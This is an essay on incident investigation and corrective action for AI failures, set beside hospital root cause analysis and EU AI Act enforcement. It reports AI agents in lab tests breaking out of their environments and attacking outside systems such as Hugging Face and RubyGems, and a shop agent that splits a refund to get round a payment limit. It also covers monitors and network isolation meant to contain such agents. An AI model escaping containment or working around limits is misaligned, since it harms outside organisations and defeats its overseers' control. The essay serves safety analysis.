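The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

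Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but the reports of formal investigations mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

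These were tests, which creates a legal difficulty because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around the sale and use of products. The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

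Other lawyers think the Commission's view could be right. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch think in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office, but not one in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this report was missing and that the Act required it.

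The exemption would be hard to apply to a model that a company already sells, even if the company was only testing it. It fits OpenAI's unreleased research model much better, and that model ran most of the agents in the attack. The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, but the lawyers who doubt it have a strong argument from the text. The legal outcome doesn't change what caused the break-in, so an investigator should not leave out a cause because it falls outside a regulator's powers.

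### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Singh objects to describing the agents in the Hugging Face incident as "going rogue". He argues that this treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. OpenAI had given the agents what he and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to pursue a task. A company that does this remains responsible for enforcing the limits, even if it could not predict what the agents would do.

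The evidence mostly supports him. Staff had seen warnings weeks earlier, and stopping the test would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running during those tests. OpenAI tried the monitor on an incident it already understood, so the result may overstate the monitor's effectiveness, but it still shows that a safeguard was missing.

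The opposing view is that the model's dispositions are also a cause. Ezell and colleagues argue that training and design choices can predispose agents to failures and account for whole classes of incidents. Anthropic's replays support this, because some models refused steps that others took in the same situation. An investigator who looked only at the network settings would have missed this difference.

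This view does not excuse OpenAI, which trained the agents as well as running the test and so is responsible for their dispositions too. Distinguishing the provider's responsibility from the deployer's matters more when they are separate companies. PocketOS could not change how its coding agent's model behaved, but it could have looked for stray access tokens. Even without being able to see the token, the model's provider could train the model to ask before deleting anything.

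Calling an agent "rogue" is accurate if it means that the agent went beyond what anyone had authorised. But "rogue" and "misconfiguration" are both misleading as explanations. The first can protect the operator's reputation, and the second can protect the model's. An investigator can test both explanations by replaying the incident with a different model in the same setting, and with the same model in a safer setting.

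### Giving each assumption an owner

The instructions for the shop's payment tool explained its limit, but nobody at the shop was responsible for checking how the limit affected refunds. Article 26 did not apply, and it might not have solved this problem even if it had. It requires deployers to follow the instructions but does not expressly require them to test whether they have understood them.

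A provider should state what it designed the system to do, the conditions it tested, the known ways it fails, and which safeguards are off by default. It should also state what it assumes about users. These statements need numbers where possible, because a Patriot crew could do little with a warning about "very long run times". The deployer should then confirm that its own use fits, and test the assumptions that would do most harm if they were false. For the shop, that might look like this:

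| The provider states | The shop confirms | Owner at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The £50 limit applies to each payment; the order limit is off by default | Whether the tool accepts two test payments of £30 on one late return | Payments manager |
| After a rejection, the agent may look for another way to settle a complaint | What the agent does in 40 staged complaints after the tool rejects a refund | Head of customer support |
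| The provider tested human review with 50 payments a day | Whether the reviewer notices a planted split refund among her usual 300 | The reviewer's manager |

The owner of an assumption needs the authority to pause the agent and enough time to repeat the check. The provider has to tell the owner when it changes the model or a default setting, and the shop has to tell the owner when it gives the agent a new task. The reviewer should not own the third assumption, because she can't reduce her own workload. If no manager is willing to own an assumption, the shop should not let the agent depend on it.

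## Choosing corrections and checking that they work

Safety engineers prefer corrections that work even when people are tired, busy or new to the job. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs used this principle to rank corrections for hospitals. The table adapts the version in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* to the online shop whose agent split a £240 refund into five payments.

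| Correction | In a hospital | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Replace a revolving door that patients fall in with a sliding one | Stop the agent from paying refunds on late returns |
| Enforce a limit by design | Use tubing that fits only the right connector | Switch on the payment tool's limit for each order |
| Add a check | Have two nurses calculate a risky dose independently | Add order totals to the reviewer's list |
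| Warn, train or rewrite a procedure | Show staff how to use an awkward machine | Tell the reviewer to look out for split refunds |

How people carry out a check also affects its strength. IHI rates a check as an intermediate correction when two people calculate independently, but puts it in the weakest group when the second person only reviews the first person's calculation. The shop's check is of the weaker kind, because the reviewer looks over payments that the agent has already chosen.

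The strongest correction isn't always the best one. If the shop stopped the agent from paying late refunds, staff would have to handle every one, whereas switching on the order limit takes minutes and would stop nearly all split refunds. Weak corrections can also be useful. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, says in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* that training and policy changes are often necessary but unlikely to be enough on their own.

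### Four ways to correct a mismatch

When a failure comes from a mismatch, the owner can change the system, restrict its use, correct the deployer's belief, or monitor the assumption and stop the system when it fails. All four were possible for the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose clock error grew as it ran until the battery could no longer track a Scud. The Army changed the system with new software, which arrived the day after the failure. It could also have restricted the battery's use by making the computer restart every eight hours, told crews that the battery would lose its target after about 20 hours of continuous running, or shown them the hours since the last restart and sounded an alarm at eight.

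Changing the system is usually the strongest correction and often the slowest. A restriction is quicker and can be nearly as strong if the system enforces it. But a forced restart would have left the battery unable to detect threats for 60 to 90 seconds, perhaps during an attack, so the crew would have needed some control over its timing. Peerally and colleagues use the term "risk migration" for corrections that create new risks like this one.

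Correcting deployers' mistaken beliefs is a weak fix because people forget, and their replacements may never hear the correction. Even people who remember it may not be protected, as the second 737 MAX crash suggests. The strength of monitoring depends on what happens after an alarm, and a system that stops itself is much safer than one that e-mails a manager.

### Why a line in the prompt is a weak correction

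Prompt instructions that forbid an action make an AI agent less likely to take it, but the action is still possible. Training has roughly the same effect on a nurse. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked despite an instruction not to.

The best evidence for prompts comes from OpenAI, which built a test after the Hugging Face break-in to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the simple prompts it uses in research with the system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. This change could reduce the rate of such attacks by more than 99%.

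That is a large improvement for little effort, but the experiment changed the software as well as the prompt, so the prompt may not account for all of it. Even a 1% rate might not have been low enough. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so 1% would be seven agents, and it took only one to find the exposed credentials and post them for the others to use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, as happened in Anthropic's tests, the statement becomes false but the instruction still applies. A deployer should add such an instruction the same day, then start work on a stronger correction.

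### What the evidence from hospitals shows

Researchers have studied root cause analysis most closely in health care, and the results are discouraging. Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. None of these measures physically kept the wrong lens out of the operating room, and a year later a different surgeon there chose the wrong lens for another patient.

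Larger studies suggest that such weak corrections are typical. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from one American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any solution. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded the 760 recommendations in 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded 1,006 recommendations from 300 Australian investigations of very serious incidents.

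| Study | Strong | Medium | Weak | Training, as a share of all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 20% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 2% | 15% | 82% | 61% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 6% | 51% | 43% | 16% |

(Some Australian recommendations received more than one grade, and the percentages are shares of all the grades.)

*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of earlier studies, likewise found that less than 7% of recommendations could count as strong. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of planned actions. If those rates applied equally to strong and weak actions, 100 recommendations like the Australian ones would lead to about three or four strong changes.

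These grades are predictions of how well a correction should work, and the researchers did not measure whether the corrections worked. There is little evidence about later harm. Kellogg and colleagues found that surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, even though the hospital analysed each case. After one case, the investigators concluded that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects teams would have left behind without the analyses.

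Bowditch and colleagues write that little evidence links incident investigations in health care to less harm. Hospitals have seldom tried the corrections that the ranking favours, so this counts more against weak corrections than against looking for causes. It doesn't prove that stronger corrections would have worked better, though engineers in other industries have good reasons to expect that they would.

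### The defenders' reply and RCA2

Defenders of root cause analysis mostly blame its problems on how hospitals do it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a column answering that year's critics, says "The RCA is not dead". Even Peerally and colleagues call the method promising. They argue that health care borrowed it from industries such as aviation without the trained investigators who make it work there.

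Some evidence supports the view that root cause analysis fails because it is done badly. In Hong Kong, Kwok and colleagues found that the last central training for investigators had taken place in 2009. The Australian investigations identified a median of two contributing factors, while Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which human factors experts often found 15 or 16 in an aviation incident. But if every analysis that fails to prevent a recurrence counts as badly done, no result could count against the method. A fairer test would be to assign hospitals at random to the usual procedure or a better one, then compare how often similar incidents happened again.

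RCA2 ("root cause analysis and actions") is a good candidate for the better procedure. Under IHI's rules, four to six people who were not involved in the incident start work within 72 hours and finish within 45 days. They also review near misses, which are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede. The team must propose at least one correction of intermediate or greater strength. One person, never a committee, is responsible for each correction and has the authority to carry it out. Each correction has a measure, an expected result and a date for checking it. If top management rejects a correction, management must record why so that the team can propose another.

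IHI distinguishes between checking that people have made a change and checking that the change works. Suppose a hospital introduces a device that reminds staff to clean their hands. To confirm that the change has happened, the hospital could observe 100 meetings between staff and patients over a week and expect staff to use hand gel in 95 of them. To find out whether the change works, it could look for a 20% fall in infections that staff pass to patients.

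When a failure is rare, it is hard to tell whether a correction worked. Suppose a hospital implants the wrong lens once a year on average, and its correction does nothing. The chance of no wrong lens in the next *t* years is still e⁻ᵗ, or 37% for one year and 22% for 18 months. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for health care risk managers, recommends holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days and checking for 12 to 18 months that staff keep to the plan. Those checks can show whether staff have kept up the change, but 18 months is too short to show that it prevents such a rare error. Organisations that use AI have an advantage because they can often recreate a failure hundreds of times with and without the correction.

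RCA2 is clearly better designed than older forms of root cause analysis, but the Australian study can't show whether it works better in practice, because it counted them all together.

### Monitoring an assumption

A good correction can stop working when circumstances change. Assumption monitoring guards against this by giving each assumption that matters for safety an owner, an observable sign that the assumption is failing, and a planned response.

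The warning sign should appear before anyone is harmed, so complaints come too late to serve as one. Planning the response in advance also helps, because people can usually find a reason to ignore an alarm. Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Suppose a housing association uses an AI tool to sort about 1,000 letters and e-mails a week from tenants. Staff read the urgent ones the same day and the rest within ten working days. In November, a tenant writes in Polish that her carbon monoxide alarm keeps going off. The tool marks her letter as routine. Staff read it six days later, after she has spent a night in hospital.

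The investigators save the letter, the logs and the tool's exact version, and find nothing broken. The provider had tested the tool only on English letters and said so in the instructions. When the association launched the tool in March, it assumed in its risk assessment that tenants wrote in English, and 98% of letters were in English. In May the association took over several hundred flats from another landlord. Nobody was counting the letters in other languages, whose share passed 5% in June and reached 15% by November.

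To test whether language was a cause, the investigators collect 60 urgent letters in other languages and run each through the tool twice, once as written and once in English translation. The tool misses 18 originals and 4 translations, including 15 letters it misses only in the original and one it misses only in translation. If language made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 2,000 tests.

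The tool also misses about 5% of urgent letters in English. If 100 letters a week are urgent, in the same mix of languages as the rest, the expected number it misses each week is

98 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.30 = 5.5 in March, and

85 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.30 = 8.75 in November.

A manager who looked only at the total could easily overlook this rise, even though the tool is six times as likely to miss an urgent letter if it isn't in English. The association considers four corrections.

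| Correction | What it involves | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Translate every letter before the tool sorts it | Fairly strong, but the tool still missed 4 of 60 translated letters |
| Restrict its use | Have a separate program send any letter that is not clearly in English to a person | Strong, and takes five hours a week if 150 letters need two minutes each |
| Correct the belief | Tell staff that the tool is unreliable in other languages | Weak, because staff see routine letters only days later |
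| Add a line to the prompt | Tell the tool to take letters in all languages equally seriously | Weak, and unlikely to help if the tool misunderstands the letter |

It chooses the restriction. If staff miss 5% of urgent letters too, the total falls to about five a week.

To check the correction, the association slips in 60 invented urgent letters in eight languages over the next fortnight. All of them reach a person, so the association can be about 95% confident that the program misses fewer than 5% of similar letters. A random sample of letters marked routine would have been a poor test, because even in November only about nine of the roughly 900 letters marked routine each week were really urgent. A sample of 100 would have contained about one urgent letter.

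The new arrangement depends on assumptions of its own, which the association now monitors.

| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it is failing | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program recognises other languages | Head of IT | It misses any of ten planted letters in a month | Staff read all letters until someone has fixed it |
| Staff can read the letters it sends them the same day | Head of tenant services | Any letter waits overnight | Bring in temporary staff |
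| English letters still resemble those the provider tested | Head of tenant services | A new group of tenants or type of document | Staff sort those letters until someone has tested the tool on them |

The first failure was avoidable in the same way. If the association had counted languages from the start and planned to send all non-English letters to staff once they passed 5% of the total, it would have acted in June, five months before the letter in Polish. False alarms would have been very unlikely, because a typical week's 1,000 letters would include 20 non-English ones (2%), give or take about nine, and it would have taken more than 50 to trigger the change.

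### What organisations do after AI incidents

News reports give a partial picture of real responses to AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, using one news article for each entry. A language model found and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. The paper's classification extends an earlier list of ways to reduce AI risk, adding categories for responses that the list lacked or did not treat separately. The table shows how often some of the most relevant categories appeared.

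| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| An investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Denying harm or responsibility, or avoiding a response | 3–4% |

The numbers for organisations that use AI aren't comparable with those for hospitals, so they don't show that these organisations do much better, even though restricting or withdrawing a system is a strong correction. The AI numbers include any company that switches off a chatbot for a weekend or only promises an investigation. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether organisations did what they had announced, or whether it worked. Journalists are also more likely to report lawsuits than engineering fixes, which companies often keep private. The researchers generally used the first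 article linked to each incident, so they would have missed many later corrections.

The language model's work had a weakness much like the housing association's. Of the 375 extracted statements checked, 87% were faithful to the articles, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

The study classifies denial separately from attempts to reduce harm because denial can delay the information that regulators and courts need. Its figure for denial is probably too low, since a company that says nothing rarely makes the news.

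### How the laboratories' measures rank

After their agents attacked outside systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced corrections at every level of the ranking. Anthropic also paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until the first of these corrections were in place.

| Kind of correction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Removes many outgoing connections from its research computers | Checks that test tasks are solvable, so that agents have less reason to look elsewhere |
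| Enforce a limit by design | Puts high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation | Keeps security tests offline by default and blocks detected escape attempts before they run |
| Add a check | Monitors agents' reasoning and alerts staff | Verifies the network settings before each test and has the model try to escape under supervision |
| Warn, train or rewrite a procedure | Writes a protocol for responding to misaligned behaviour | States the permitted targets in every prompt and asks testing partners to follow its practices |

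Both companies are also changing how they train their models. This changes the system itself, but it ranks below blocking a connection because better training only makes a model less likely to attack, while a properly blocked connection stops it from getting out that way.

This list of corrections is much stronger than those most hospitals produce. Both companies changed the network conditions that had let the agents out, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The weaker corrections depend on people's judgement or cooperation.

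OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something worrying. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. But staff can still misjudge an alarm, and an agent can do a lot in the hour this procedure allows. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, which would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI could check the whole procedure by staging an alarm at three in the morning.

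The events Anthropic disclosed in July began with a misunderstanding with a partner about internet access. A list of good practices could be misunderstood too, so Anthropic has good reason to want the settings verified before every test. It would be safer still if the testing software first tried to reach an outside address and did not start if it connected.

Both companies also plan to have their own models search for weaknesses in the isolation. That is a sensible way to check these corrections, because it doesn't require waiting for another break-in.

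### Judging a finished analysis

IHI lists warning signs that an analysis is failing, such as blaming an individual or proposing only weak corrections, and says that any one of them is reason to revise it. One of the signs is a review that takes longer than 45 days. That limit is too strict for an AI incident that requires replays or a search of training data, provided that someone has already made the system safe. The other signs carry over well, and this checklist adapts them to failures that involve a mismatch:

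1. Is there evidence for each cause, including evidence of what people believed before the failure?
2. Did the investigators explain why any human error, or any bad decision by a model, was possible and why nothing stopped it?
3. Did they test the main causes, and compare the results with unchanged runs?
4. Would at least one correction still work if a person or a model ignored its instructions?
5. Does each correction have a deadline and one owner with the authority to carry it out?
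6. Has anyone tried to make the failure happen again since the correction?
7. Does each remaining assumption have an owner, a warning sign and a planned response?
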